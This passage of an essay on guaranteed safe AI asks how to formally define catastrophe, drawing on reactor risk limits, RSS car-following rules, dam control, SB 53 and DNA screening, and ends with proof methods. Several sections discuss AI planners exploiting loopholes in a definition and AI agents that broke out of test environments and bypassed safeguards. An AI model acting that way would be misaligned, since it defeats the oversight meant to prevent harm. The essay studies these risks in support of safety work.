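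A second kind of limit concerns how often the core may be damaged. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed new criteria for deciding which changes an operator may make to a plant without asking the NRC first. ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety, lists a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year that the plant's total risk of core damage must stay below. The risk of a large early release of radioactive material must stay below 1 in 100,000 per year. At exactly these limits, at most one in ten damaged cores could lead to a large early release.

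The safety goal that the NRC adopted in 1986 connects these figures with deaths. Under it, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying promptly in an accident. If other accidents kill about one person in 2,000 each year, the plant may add a risk of one in two million a year. A plant with a one in 100,000 chance of a large early release each year meets this goal if a neighbour's chance of dying promptly in such a release is below one in 20. That chance depends on the wind, the distance and how quickly people leave. Engineers can estimate all of these, but the frequency limit means they don't have to do so every time they modify the plant.

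Regulators sometimes revisit their safety margins. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman said the July proposal would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". The agency put the total savings at up to $1.86 billion. Among many other changes, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would offer operators an alternative to the current cooling rule. Under this alternative, the existing requirements would apply only to pipe breaks up to a certain size, chosen so that experts expect larger breaks less than once in 100,000 years per reactor. Those estimates are about 20 years old, so before relying on them again, the NRC repeated some of the fracture calculations, consulted two of the original experts and reviewed pipe failures since 2005. The proposal would also require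 operators to keep inspecting welds in the larger pipes, because the estimates assume these inspections take place.

The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, about the use of government test data, as the first major reactor reform completed under the same presidential order. The temperature limit has also survived other challenges so far, including Ralph Meyer's 2022 petition asking the NRC to abolish it (Federal Register, 2025).

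### A safe distance, and a rule about blame

A car cannot keep everything out of a 500-foot cylinder. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules for self-driving cars under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems. The best-known rule defines how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

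$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\;\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably can, at $b_{\max}$. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ for $\rho$ seconds before it responds. The first two terms are the distance it covers in that time. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The last two terms are the stopping distances of the rear and front cars.

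Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of one second, $a = 3$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. Then

$$d_{\min} = 30 + 1.5 + 136.125 - 56.25 \approx 111 \text{ metres.}$$

This distance is almost twice the 60 metres that a driver keeps by staying two seconds behind. If the designers assume the rear car can brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, it falls to 66 metres. The formula is exact, but the safety margin depends mostly on the numbers people put into it, and somebody has to decide how hard a car can reliably brake on a wet road with worn tyres.

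*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for aircraft in 2016. It proved that cars following RSS do not collide lengthwise. It also compiled the model into code while preserving the proof, and compared that code with simulated driving to find where the model and the simulation disagree.

No car that drives on public roads could satisfy a simpler definition that marks every crash as unacceptable. A car boxed in by traffic on both sides cannot escape if its neighbour swerves into it, and a car waiting at a red light cannot prevent another from hitting it from behind. A car that treated every conceivable move by other drivers as possible could therefore never go on the road. Christiano's proposal has the same problem, because no policy avoids catastrophe under every possible behaviour of the environment.

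RSS therefore defines when a car is to blame. If another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 20 metres, the situation is dangerous, but the car behind is not at fault. It has to respond properly by braking within the response time, and is to blame for a crash only if it doesn't. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) explains that there would be no accidents if every car followed the rules. The rules are also meant to permit assertive driving but forbid aggressive driving, and the line between them depends on what a society accepts.

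A definition based on blame makes the specification achievable by excluding some bad outcomes. If a drunk driver kills the passengers of a self-driving car that followed all the rules, the definition does not count the deaths as an unacceptable outcome. Traffic can tolerate such gaps because courts and police deal with the drunk driver, and traffic continues after a crash. A catastrophe that kills everyone is different, because it is just as bad if the AI system was not to blame. Dalrymple's temporary rule, which counts only the difference made by the system's own actions, makes a similar trade.

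### A simple controller behind a complex one

The software that drives a car or operates a dam's gates may be a neural network that nobody can verify. Engineers can still use it if they back it up with a simple, well-understood controller. In this arrangement, called the simplex design, the complex controller normally runs the machine, the simple one can keep it safe, and a switch selects which one is in control.

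Suppose the lake rises by at most 20 centimetres an hour even in the largest flood, and the back-up controller can stop the rise within five hours by opening the gates. The back-up then needs one metre of room, so it has to take over by the time the water reaches 94 metres. If the switch checks the level once an hour, it should act at 93.8 metres. Below that level the neural network can take any action, because even its worst decision leaves the back-up enough time. The engineers have to prove that the back-up works from every state in which it might take over, and that the switch acts in time. They only have to prove that the neural network cannot interfere with the back-up or the switch.

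The engineers define a set $R$ of recoverable states, from which the back-up can keep the system out of catastrophe in every case the model allows. The switch lets the complex controller take an action only if every state that could follow is in $R$.

RSS has a similar structure. The safe distance marks the edge of the recoverable states, and braking is the back-up. Jeannin and colleagues suggested a similar design for ACAS X, in which a monitor would check each advisory from the table and replace any that failed the safety test. They considered adding a prohibitive penalty to the optimiser instead, but noted that somebody would have to choose its size. The monitor avoids that choice, and its guarantee holds whenever the assumptions about the pilots and the aircraft's motion are true.

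The simplex design cannot correct a bad definition of an unacceptable outcome. At the dam, a back-up that opens the gates too far still floods the town. The design also needs a safe fallback. A pilot can level off and a car can usually brake, but a fallback is harder to name for an AI system that manages a country's electricity or medicine supply, because switching it off could itself cause a disaster.

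### Specifying the car without specifying a pedestrian

Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has argued that engineers should start by specifying the whole system. For a self-driving car, they can state precisely that it must always keep a certain distance from other objects while it is moving. They can't do the same for the neural network it uses to recognise pedestrians, because nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian.

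When the specification covers the behaviour of the whole car, the neural network's recognition errors matter only if they can lead the car to violate it. Mistaking a lorry for a bus does not matter, because the car's distance from the vehicle stays the same. The car still has time to stop if the network overlooks a parked van 200 metres ahead for half a second, but it may violate the specification if the network overlooks a child at 15 metres. Engineers can simulate the complete car, search for the recognition errors that lead to a violation, and derive a requirement for the network from them, without having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

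As at the dam, the specification applies to any controller, including one that nobody understands. But the simulated street has to contain objects with positions, and its programmers put them there. For a car this is reasonable, since people know what a pedestrian is and roughly how one moves. The difficulty of definition has moved from the software to the world model, and it is only as small there as the world is simple. (Whether such terms continue to refer to the right things is a separate problem, which also affects aircraft and reactors.)

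### Why these definitions work

These successes have several conditions in common, and a general AI system meets few of them.

Engineers knew about mid-air collisions from real accidents before they defined them as an unacceptable outcome. A collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956 accelerated work on collision avoidance. AIN recounts that Congress made TCAS II compulsory after a small Piper hit an Aeromexico DC-9 over Cerritos, California, in 1986. Some AI hazards, such as an engineered pathogen or a nuclear war, are equally familiar, and people could write limits for them, but others may have no precedent.

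The physics is also well understood. The path of a climbing aircraft consists of a parabola and a straight line, and stopping distance depends on speed and braking force. People are the least certain part even of these systems, and Jeannin and colleagues could model the pilot's behaviour only as a delay and an acceleration. An AI system that negotiates, persuades or trades affects the world mostly through people, whose reactions have no comparable bounds.

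Each definition also covers a limited domain. The cladding rule, for example, names the materials it applies to. When a design falls outside the domain, the old limits may not be enough, and the ACRS letter gives a current example. Parts of the American reactor rules grew out of experience with plants cooled by ordinary water, and the committee doubts that they are obviously sufficient for designs with new coolants. In some very small reactors, a sudden surge in the nuclear reaction could be much worse than a loss of cooling, so the committee asked the NRC to clarify whether its draft method for assessing sites covers such surges. Even specialists with half a century of data face this problem when they move from one kind of reactor to another. A general AI system is designed to have no fixed domain. Its owners could restrict it, for instance to designing solar cells, which would recover much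 of what makes engineering specifications work, but the system would no longer be general.

Finally, people in these domains rarely search for gaps in the definition, and regulators plan for the cases when they do. Under the NRC's proposal, a single change to a plant may raise the yearly risk of core damage by less than one in two million. An operator could split a dangerous change into 200 small ones and add almost one in 10,000, so the proposal also limits the total. But pilots don't want to enter the cylinder, and a storm is no more likely to hit a valley because hydrologists overlooked it. Engineers can therefore reasonably ignore a gap that matters once in a million years.

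A capable AI planner compares huge numbers of plans and picks the one that best serves its goal among those the definition permits. If it finds a plan that exploits a gap in the definition and scores even slightly better than plans that don't, it will choose that plan. So even if natural events would reach a gap only once in a million years, the planner could exploit it on the first day.

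## What could a formal definition of catastrophe say?

A planner may exploit any gap in a definition, so the drafters have to decide how far to trust conditions that are merely easy to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues call these conditions proxies. A proxy may match people's judgement of harm in ordinary circumstances but stop matching it once a system optimises against the proxy, an effect called Goodhart's law. For example, the number of patients in hospital is a fair proxy for the severity of an epidemic, but a planner that had to keep the number low could close the hospitals.

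Researchers and legislators have suggested several definitions, some of which are simple proxies. Definitions that come closer to what people fear require drafters to answer more questions about human values, which drafters sometimes do without noticing.

### Limits and red lines

The most direct option is to copy the engineers and set a limit on a physical quantity. Ordinary air is about 21 per cent oxygen, so the drafters could mark as catastrophic every trajectory on which the air in any city falls below 19.5 per cent oxygen. This would cover every way of suffocating a city, including ways that nobody has thought of, because it depends only on the effect. But it would miss a pathogen. Writing such a limit requires few value judgments, but the drafters would need a list of quantities that together cover every disaster.

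Formal definitions can also forbid actions. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, advocates behavioural "red lines", things an AI system must never do, no matter who asks. His examples include copying itself without permission and breaking into other computers. He wants to require developers to show that their systems will not cross these lines. Developers would first have to learn to predict and control their systems, which is part of the proposal's appeal.

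A red line against self-copying is easy to formalise. Let $M$ be the list of machines that are allowed to hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A trajectory is unacceptable if, at any moment, a copy of the weights exists on a machine outside $M$. This red line is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a monitor can check for violations while the system runs.

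Red lines work best when an action is dangerous long before anybody is hurt. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have recently broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A red line against unauthorised access would count a break-in from the first login, while a definition based on deaths would exclude it if nobody died.

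"Unauthorised" is difficult to define. Suppose an agent finds a working password in a shared folder, or asks an employee to run a command and the employee agrees. Whether the agent had permission depends on contracts, job descriptions and what the employee understood. The red line therefore relies on rules about who may permit what, as well as on technical facts. It can also forbid too much, since companies hire security testers to break into their computers and may want an AI system to do the same job.

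Dalrymple and colleagues list some narrower properties that developers could aim for soon, such as a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time. These are easier to prove because they concern a single device. They also cover fewer harms, since an agent that stays on its own hardware can still send a harmful instruction to someone else's machine.

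### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have preferred to count victims. California enacted its SB 53 in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the text. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

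- it gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

Leaving aside the exclusions, a formal version would mark a trajectory if it contains an incident $e$ with

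$$\big(n(e) > 50 \;\lor\; m(e) > 10^9\big) \;\land\; \big(W(e) \lor A(e) \lor E(e)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of people killed or seriously injured, $m$ is the damage in dollars, and $W$, $A$ and $E$ stand for the weapon, the autonomous crime and the escape.

It is easy to overlook the "and" in the middle, which requires both the harm and one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law, presents the casualties and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, a model that escapes its developer's control meets the definition even if nobody is hurt. Under the statute, the escape must also threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. The guide also gives the number as "50 or more" instead of "more than 50", which will probably never mislead a human reader but would have a verifier checking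 a different predicate.

The statute clearly covers the case that worries legislators most, in which a model helps somebody build a biological weapon that kills thousands. It may miss harm spread over many incidents. If an agent stole the insulin from 1,000 hospitals in separate thefts and 40 patients died at each, it would kill 40,000 people, but no incident would exceed the limit unless a court treated the thefts as one. The American nuclear regulator closes a similar gap by limiting the total effect of many small changes to a plant. The statute's list of covered conduct leaves other gaps. If an AI dispatcher made a mistake while a human supervisor watched, and two trains collided and killed 200 people, the definition would not apply, because the system did not help with a weapon, act without supervision or escape anyone's control.

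Some of the exclusions are political, such as the one for risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Under it, a war that the government lawfully fought with AI would not count as a catastrophe, however many people died. An analysis for the California Assembly also mentions an exemption for lost share value, but the enacted definition doesn't include it, and the enacted text defines property to include intangible property. A court might therefore have to decide whether a cyberattack that reduces a company's market value by $1 billion is a catastrophe.

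The threshold is also a choice. An earlier version of the bill, also analysed for the California Assembly, required more than 100 victims instead of more than 50. Both versions count a serious injury the same as a death, and neither distinguishes an event just over the threshold from human extinction. These definitions are very coarse, but that doesn't matter for preventing extinction, because any plan that kills everyone would exceed either threshold.

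A formal version would have more trouble with the borrowed legal concepts. Murder, for example, depends on the killer's state of mind, so somebody would have to define malice in a machine. The statute can leave this open because it mostly creates duties to publish and report, and a court can interpret the words afterwards. It also requires a state agency to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers it covers, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

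New York's RAISE Act was narrower while it was still a bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Suppose a model raises the chance of a deadly attack from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The model then accounts for four fifths of the risk, but the attack is still improbable. If "probable" means more likely than not, the bill would not have covered this case, though it could well be a foreseeable and material risk under California's definition.

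Britain has no such definition. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. It thinks the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for the decision. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the committee is asking for a catastrophe predicate and a tolerated probability. California supplies something like the predicate but no number for the probability, since "foreseeable and material" could mean one in ten or one in a million. The committee also warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. Without a common definition, the two sides may be assessing different things.

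### Worse than it would have been

A death count can include many deaths that the AI system did not contribute to. SB 53 addresses this with the phrase "materially contribute". The philosopher Sander Beckers and the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have tried to define this idea precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, adapt their definition.

The definition requires a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. The equations make it possible to work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Let $o_x$ be the outcome that followed the action $x$, and $o_{x'}$ the outcome that would have followed a different action $x'$. Each outcome has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, and $d$ is a default utility, the level that is normal in the circumstances. Using a simple notion of cause, the action $x$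 does harm if

$$u(o_x) < d \quad\text{and}\quad u(o_{x'}) > u(o_x) \;\text{ for some available } x'.$$

So the result has to be worse than normal, and something else the agent could have done would have led to a better one.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same infection, of whom 100 would die without a certain drug and 20 die with it. Of those 20, 19 would have died anyway, and the other would have recovered without the drug but has an allergy to it that nobody knew about. Let survival have utility 1 and death 0, and let $d$ be 0.9, the average utility without the drug.

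If the hospital gives the drug, it harms the allergic patient, whose utility is 0 and would otherwise have been 1. It does not harm the other 19, because they would have died either way. Most people would draw this distinction, which a simple count of 20 deaths would miss. But if the hospital withholds the drug, it harms the 81 patients whom the drug would have saved. A rule that the hospital must never harm anyone therefore forbids both options. A limit on the number of people harmed would work better, since giving the drug harms one patient and withholding it harms 81.

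Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson compare the outcome with what would have happened under a fixed default action. If the default is to give no drug, withholding it never counts as harm, while giving it has an expected harm of 0.001 per patient because one patient in 1,000 is allergic. Their agent maximises expected utility minus a weight $\lambda$ times the expected harm. Giving the drug scores $0.98 - 0.001\lambda$ and withholding it scores 0.90, so the agent gives the drug unless $\lambda$ is above 80. The 81 deaths that count as harm under the other definition do not count under this one, solely because of the choice of default.

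The simple test for causes also fails in some cases. If two AI systems each put a lethal dose of poison into the same reservoir, then by that test neither harmed anybody, because everyone would have died from the other dose. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the full definition of causation is more complicated than the one they give. One reason it is more complicated is that it has to handle such cases.

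Defining catastrophe as harm to a large number of people also requires the verifier to compare at least two trajectories, the actual one and the one that would have followed from another choice. Checking whether the dam's level exceeded 95 metres takes only one. Nobody can observe the trajectory that didn't happen, so if the world model is wrong about it, no later measurement will reveal the mistake.

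This definition also encodes more of human values than the others, because $u$ ranks every outcome and $d$ fixes what people may normally expect. If $d$ followed current conditions, a system could lower living standards a little in each generation without pushing anyone far below normal. The drafters can avoid most of the ranking by giving $u$ only two values, alive and dead, as in the example. The definition then picks out deaths that the system caused, a stricter version of California's count. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition only a starting point and concede that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

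A possible shortcut for a chatbot is to forbid advice that the system itself believes is harmful. The verifier would then not need a detailed model of what happens after somebody follows the advice, but this approach would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

### Where a person ends

Dalrymple's favourite approach uses boundaries, which don't require utilities. The AI researcher Andrew Critch formalised boundaries with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

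Critch divides the world at time $t$ into a person's interior $V_t$, an active boundary $A_t$ through which the person acts, a passive boundary $P_t$ through which the world affects the person, and the environment $E_t$. The amount by which the environment bypasses the passive boundary is

$$I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}\,;\, E_t \;\big|\; V_t, A_t, P_t\big).$$

This is the amount of information, in bits, that the environment's current state provides about the person's state a moment later, to someone who already knows the person's interior and boundary. If it is zero, whatever reached the person came through the passive boundary.

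Suppose $P$ consists of what a person sees and hears. A letter changes its reader only through the eyes, so it adds nothing to the measure. A knife adds to it, because its position a moment earlier predicts a wound that the signals at the eyes and ears do not fully explain. A virus in the air predicts next week's fever in the same way. Dalrymple treats cancer differently from violence and pandemics because nothing in the environment helps to predict when a cell will mutate inside the body and grow into a tumour.

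Cancer can also have outside causes, such as tobacco smoke, sunlight and some viruses, so a strict version of the definition would flag a cigarette. A surgeon who removes a tumour also crosses the body's boundary. To distinguish the surgeon from a murderer, the drafters need to add consent and specify when it is valid.

A deeper difficulty is that the formula detects violence only if the drafters include legitimate channels in $P$, such as food and ordinary air, and exclude illegitimate ones, such as bullets. Anything that reaches the inside of a body must first pass through its surface. If $P$ were the complete physical state of that surface at every moment, it would already include the knife entering the skin, and the measure would be zero for every murder. Most of the formula's value judgments are therefore in the choice of which channels to include in $P$.

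A boundary can also remain intact while the person inside it dies. Somebody who buys all the grain in a region and burns it has put nothing into anyone's body. A rule against crossings misses starvation, in which the trouble is that too little comes in. (It also allows anything that a system can achieve by talking, since words arrive through the ears.)

The drafters must also decide what has a boundary. An embryo, a cow and a country might each have one, and the drafters cannot use a theorem to determine which of them count. Dalrymple wants AI systems to respect boundaries at several levels of the world model, but these levels can conflict. Some vaccines, for example, cross the boundaries of a person's cells to protect the person. As with harm, the verifier cannot tell from one trajectory whether a boundary has been violated, because the measure depends on the probabilities of many trajectories.

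### A protein that opens a cell

A customer could order parts of a dangerous virus from a company that makes DNA. This threat may be simple enough for a definition that avoids most of these questions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sketches an AI system that would screen DNA orders. It would reject sequences that somebody could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept those that could benefit human health.

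Andrew Dickson, a critic of the guaranteed safe AI programme, considers this far out of reach. He argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one deliberately simple cell with about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. A team at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

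Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that this much detail would be necessary only to predict how ill somebody will become. To establish that a virus is harmless, it is enough to show that it cannot get into a human cell. She would take every protein that the virus encodes and every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair in a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The test marks a sequence $s$ if

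$$\exists\, p \in \text{proteins}(s),\; \exists\, q \in \text{surface proteins}: \; p \text{ can open the cell through } q.$$

A virus has to enter cells to multiply, so a virus that cannot enter human cells cannot infect people. A conservative definition does not depend on predicting the course of a disease from a genome, which Dickson is right that nobody can do.

Her test needs much less computation than simulating a body, but still a lot. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells display 3,000, there are 90,000 pairs to check. A sphere of watery material with a radius of 100 nanometres contains roughly 400 million atoms, about a fifth as many as the simple cell of 2022. A proof also has to show that entry cannot happen, which is harder than running a simulation in which it does not. Faster methods that estimate whether two proteins will bind would give a score, and somebody would have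 to establish how often the score is wrong.

The test also blocks useful products, as Ammann acknowledges. Some gene therapies use a modified virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells, so they must enter cells to work. She proposes using the test as the first stage of a larger system, in which scientists would look for an antibody against each sequence it marks. Companies could make the sequence if an antibody existed and would refuse if none could exist. Hospitals could produce the antibodies on site, and monitoring stations would search environmental samples for the marked sequences. She says this is beyond current capabilities.

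The gaps are easier to list here than for the broader definitions, because the condition is so specific:

- A virus of wheat or rice passes, since it cannot enter a human cell, although it could cause a famine.
- Some toxins never enter cells. Cone snails make small proteins that paralyse by blocking channels on the outside of nerve cells.
- Influenza attaches to a sugar on the cell surface. A model that included the surface proteins but left out the sugars on them could miss the cause of the 1918 pandemic.
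- A harmless virus can mutate after somebody has made it.

The drafters could fix the third gap with a better model of the membrane. The other gaps require a different definition, because the test covers only viruses that can infect humans in the form ordered. The test contains hardly any human values beyond the decision to protect people but not animals or crops, and it is precise mostly because it is so narrow.

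### Combining and ranking the definitions

The drafters can use several definitions at once. If $K$ is the set of truly catastrophic trajectories and two predicates mark the sets $C_1$ and $C_2$, then joining them with "or" leaves the loopholes

$$K \setminus (C_1 \cup C_2) = (K \setminus C_1) \cap (K \setminus C_2),$$

which are only the disasters that both predicates miss. The wheat virus passes the cell-entry test, but a count of deaths would catch it if the world model predicts the famine. The price is that the system has to avoid everything that either predicate marks. SB 53 joins its casualty count to its list of conduct with "and", which has the opposite effect. It forbids less, and it has the loopholes of both.

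Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7, by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Level 0 is no specification. At level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions, and at level 2, a black-box AI interprets instructions in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal conditions for limited properties. At level 4, the condition is a logical formula, but neural networks recognise some of its concepts. At level 5, AI systems write the specification in parts, and people audit every part. Level 6 is a hand-written specification of comprehensive safety, and level 7 covers everything people might want in any context.

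Red lines and the cell-entry test belong at level 3. SB 53 as written is closest to level 1, because officials and courts apply it by judgement. A formal version of SB 53 would reach level 4 if engineers trained a network to recognise "serious injury" in a world model. The definitions based on harm and boundaries are meant to reach level 6, but they would drop to level 4 if a network had to supply the utilities or identify the people.

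A higher level is not always better. The scale doesn't measure how likely each approach is to succeed, and only the top two levels require the specification to be comprehensive. For example, a fully audited, AI-written rule that a lift must never move with its doors open would be level 5, two levels above a test for viruses that can infect people.

| Definition | A case it handles well | A case it gets wrong | Values it contains | Level |
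|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Any cause of suffocation in a city | A pathogen that leaves the air unchanged | Few, mainly the choice of quantities | 3 |
| Red lines | A break-in that has hurt nobody yet | An employee runs the command for the agent | Rules about who may permit what | 3 |
| Deaths and money | A biological weapon that kills thousands | 1,000 separate thefts with 40 deaths each | Criminal law, and which deaths to exclude | 1, or 4 if formalised |
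| Causal harm | Patients who would have died anyway | Two lethal doses in one reservoir | A ranking of outcomes and a normal level | 6, or 4 with learned parts |
| Boundaries of persons | Violence and pandemics | Starvation, or a surgeon's knife | Who has a boundary and what may cross it | 6, or 4 with learned parts |
| Entry into human cells | A virus that cannot infect people | A wheat virus passes and a gene therapy fails | Almost none beyond protecting humans | 3 |

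## How does a definition of catastrophe become a guarantee?

Once the drafters settle on a definition, someone has to prove that the system avoids everything that fits the definition. For the dam, where catastrophe means a water level above 95 metres, the main step of the proof fits in a small table.

Suppose the river raises the lake by between 0 and 2 metres a day. The controller releases nothing while the level is below 90 metres. At 90 metres or above, it releases enough water to lower the lake by 2 metres a day. If today's level is $h$, the inflow is $w$ and the release is $u$, tomorrow's level is $h + w - u$. The engineers divide all possible levels into four ranges, or cells, and work out which cells the level can move to from each one.

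| Level today | Release | Level tomorrow | Cells it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | 0 | Below 92 | Below 90, or 90 to 92 |
| From 90 to just under 92 | 2 | From 88 to just under 92 | Below 90, or 90 to 92 |
| From 92 to 95 | 2 | From 90 to 95 | 90 to 92, or 92 to 95 |
| Above 95 (marked) | 2 | Above 93 | 92 to 95, or above 95 |

The first two cells lead only to each other, so if the lake starts below 90 metres, it ends every day below 92 and never reaches the marked cell, however long the dam operates.

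The set "below 92 metres" is an inductive invariant, which means that it contains every starting state and no marked state, and that no step leads out of it. People can therefore check a claim about every possible future by checking a claim about a single day.

The coarse definition keeps this check short because the engineers compare the invariant with only one number, 95. If the definition set a separate limit for each month and each of ten gate positions, the model would have to track the month and the gates, and the table could grow from 4 rows to 480.

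The margin between 92 and 95 metres also covers rises within a day, which the table leaves out because it compares levels only once a day. If all the rain arrives in the morning, before the gates have released anything, a lake that starts the day just under 92 metres could stand at almost 94 by noon, which is still below the limit.

### A simplified model that leaves nothing out

The table is a very crude description of a lake. It allows a level of 60 metres today and 91 tomorrow, because "below 90" can lead to "90 to 92". A real lake could not rise that much in a day, since the river adds at most 2 metres. But the mistake is harmless, because it adds behaviour to the model without removing any.

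A model of this kind is a sound over-approximation. Let $F(x)$ be the set of states that can really follow the state $x$, let $\alpha(x)$ be the cell that contains $x$, and let $\hat F(c)$ be the cells that the model allows after the cell $c$. The model is sound if, for every real state $x$,

$$x' \in F(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(x') \in \hat F(\alpha(x)).$$

In words, the model allows every step that the real system can take. If we replace each state in a real trajectory with its cell, the resulting sequence is therefore a trajectory of the model. So if no trajectory of the model reaches a marked cell, no real trajectory can reach a marked state, provided that every cell containing a marked state is itself marked. Dalrymple and colleagues define a similar relation for models with probabilities and call it a sound abstraction. Their most ambitious kind of world model would be a verified sound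 abstraction of the laws of physics.

The argument does not work in reverse. Suppose the engineers use only two cells, "at most 95" and "above 95", and record only that the controller releases between 0 and 2 metres a day. This model allows a day that starts at 94 metres, has 2 metres of inflow and no release, and ends at 96. The real controller always releases water at 94 metres, so this can't happen. The two-cell model is still sound, but it is too imprecise to prove that the level stays at or below 95 metres.

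Soundness is therefore different from precision. A forecast that is within 10 centimetres of the lake's actual level on 99 days out of 100 is precise but not sound, because the flood may come on the hundredth day. The forecast "Tomorrow's level will be below 92 metres" is imprecise, but it is sound and is enough for the proof.

This is why nobody has to prove exactly what the system will do. The proof uses only one fact about the controller, that it releases at least 2 metres a day whenever the level is 90 or higher. The same proof would cover a neural network that released 2.7 metres on one such day and 3.1 on the next, even if nobody could explain the difference.

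Dalrymple and colleagues want to treat people in a similar way. They doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Instead, the world model could contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to check the specification against all of them. (Soundness also assumes that $\alpha$ puts real situations into the right cells, which is a separate problem.)

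### Adding chance

A firm limit of 2 metres a day is unrealistic. Suppose the hydrologists will say only that, on any given day, the inflow exceeds 2 metres with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. If no such day occurs during the year, the earlier proof applies. So the level can pass 95 metres only if at least one of the 365 days is a bad one, and

$$P(\text{above 95 within a year}) \;\le\; 365 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.00365,$$

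or just under 0.37 per cent. This holds even if storms come in clusters, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

If the chance of a bad day is at most 1 in 100,000 whatever the weather was before, the engineers can multiply the daily probabilities of avoiding one instead. The probability of a year without a bad day is then at least $(1 - 0.00001)^{365}$, or about 99.64 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same formula, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, to errors in the world model. The dam's model is "at most 2 metres a day", which is wrong on a bad day. The engineers can leave storms that exceed this limit out of the model and count them as model error, or include them and count them in the proven risk. Either way, the calculation is pessimistic because it treats every bad day as a catastrophe, although a single day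 with an inflow of 2.1 metres would do no damage.

The hydrologists may also disagree. Suppose one puts the daily probability of a bad day at 1 in 100,000, and another, who expects the climate to change, puts it at 1 in 20,000. The engineers could average the two estimates and get a yearly risk of about 1.1 per cent, but this would be too low if the second hydrologist is right. With a credal set, they keep both estimates and everything in between, and calculate the risk for the worst member. This gives an upper bound of about 1.8 per cent, which holds whichever hydrologist is right.

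Dalrymple, writing as davidad, describes credal sets as a conservative extension of Bayesian probability theory. They replace a single number with a range, an idea taken from interval arithmetic. He requires the sets to be convex, which means that any weighted mixture of two members is also a member. The expected value under a mixture always lies between the expected values under the members being mixed, so the engineers can find the worst case by checking only the extreme members.

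The most pessimistic probability in a credal set determines the bound. If a third hydrologist thinks the probability might be 1 in 1,000 a day, the bound rises to about 31 per cent. If nobody will rule out any probability, it rises to 100 per cent, which is true but gives no useful guarantee.

### Barrier certificates

For systems with more variables, a table of cells soon becomes unmanageable. Engineers can instead look for a function that gives every state a danger score. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, describe software that searches for such functions, known as barrier certificates. The score $B(x)$ is never negative, and it has to satisfy three conditions:

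- $B(x) \ge 1$ in every marked state;
- $B(x) \le \eta$ in every starting state;
- from every unmarked state, the expected score after one step is at most $B(x) + r$.

It follows that

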